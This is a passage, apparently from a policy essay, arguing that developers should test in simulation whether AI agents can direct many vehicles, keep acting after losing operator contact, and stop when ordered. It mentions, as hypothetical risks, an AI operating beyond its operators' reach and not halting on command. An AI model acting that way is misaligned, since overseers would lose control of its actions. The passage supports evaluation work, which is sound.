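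These reasons are weaker for AI agents that can operate machines than they were for chatbots. A developer could test in simulation whether a model can direct many vehicles at once, keep doing so after losing contact with its operators, and stop when ordered to. This would not require a new kind of research, since Anthropic has tested Claude with a robot dog and AISI has tested models on simulated industrial controls. Without such testing, the absence of conventional weapons from official assessments is not evidence that the risk is low.
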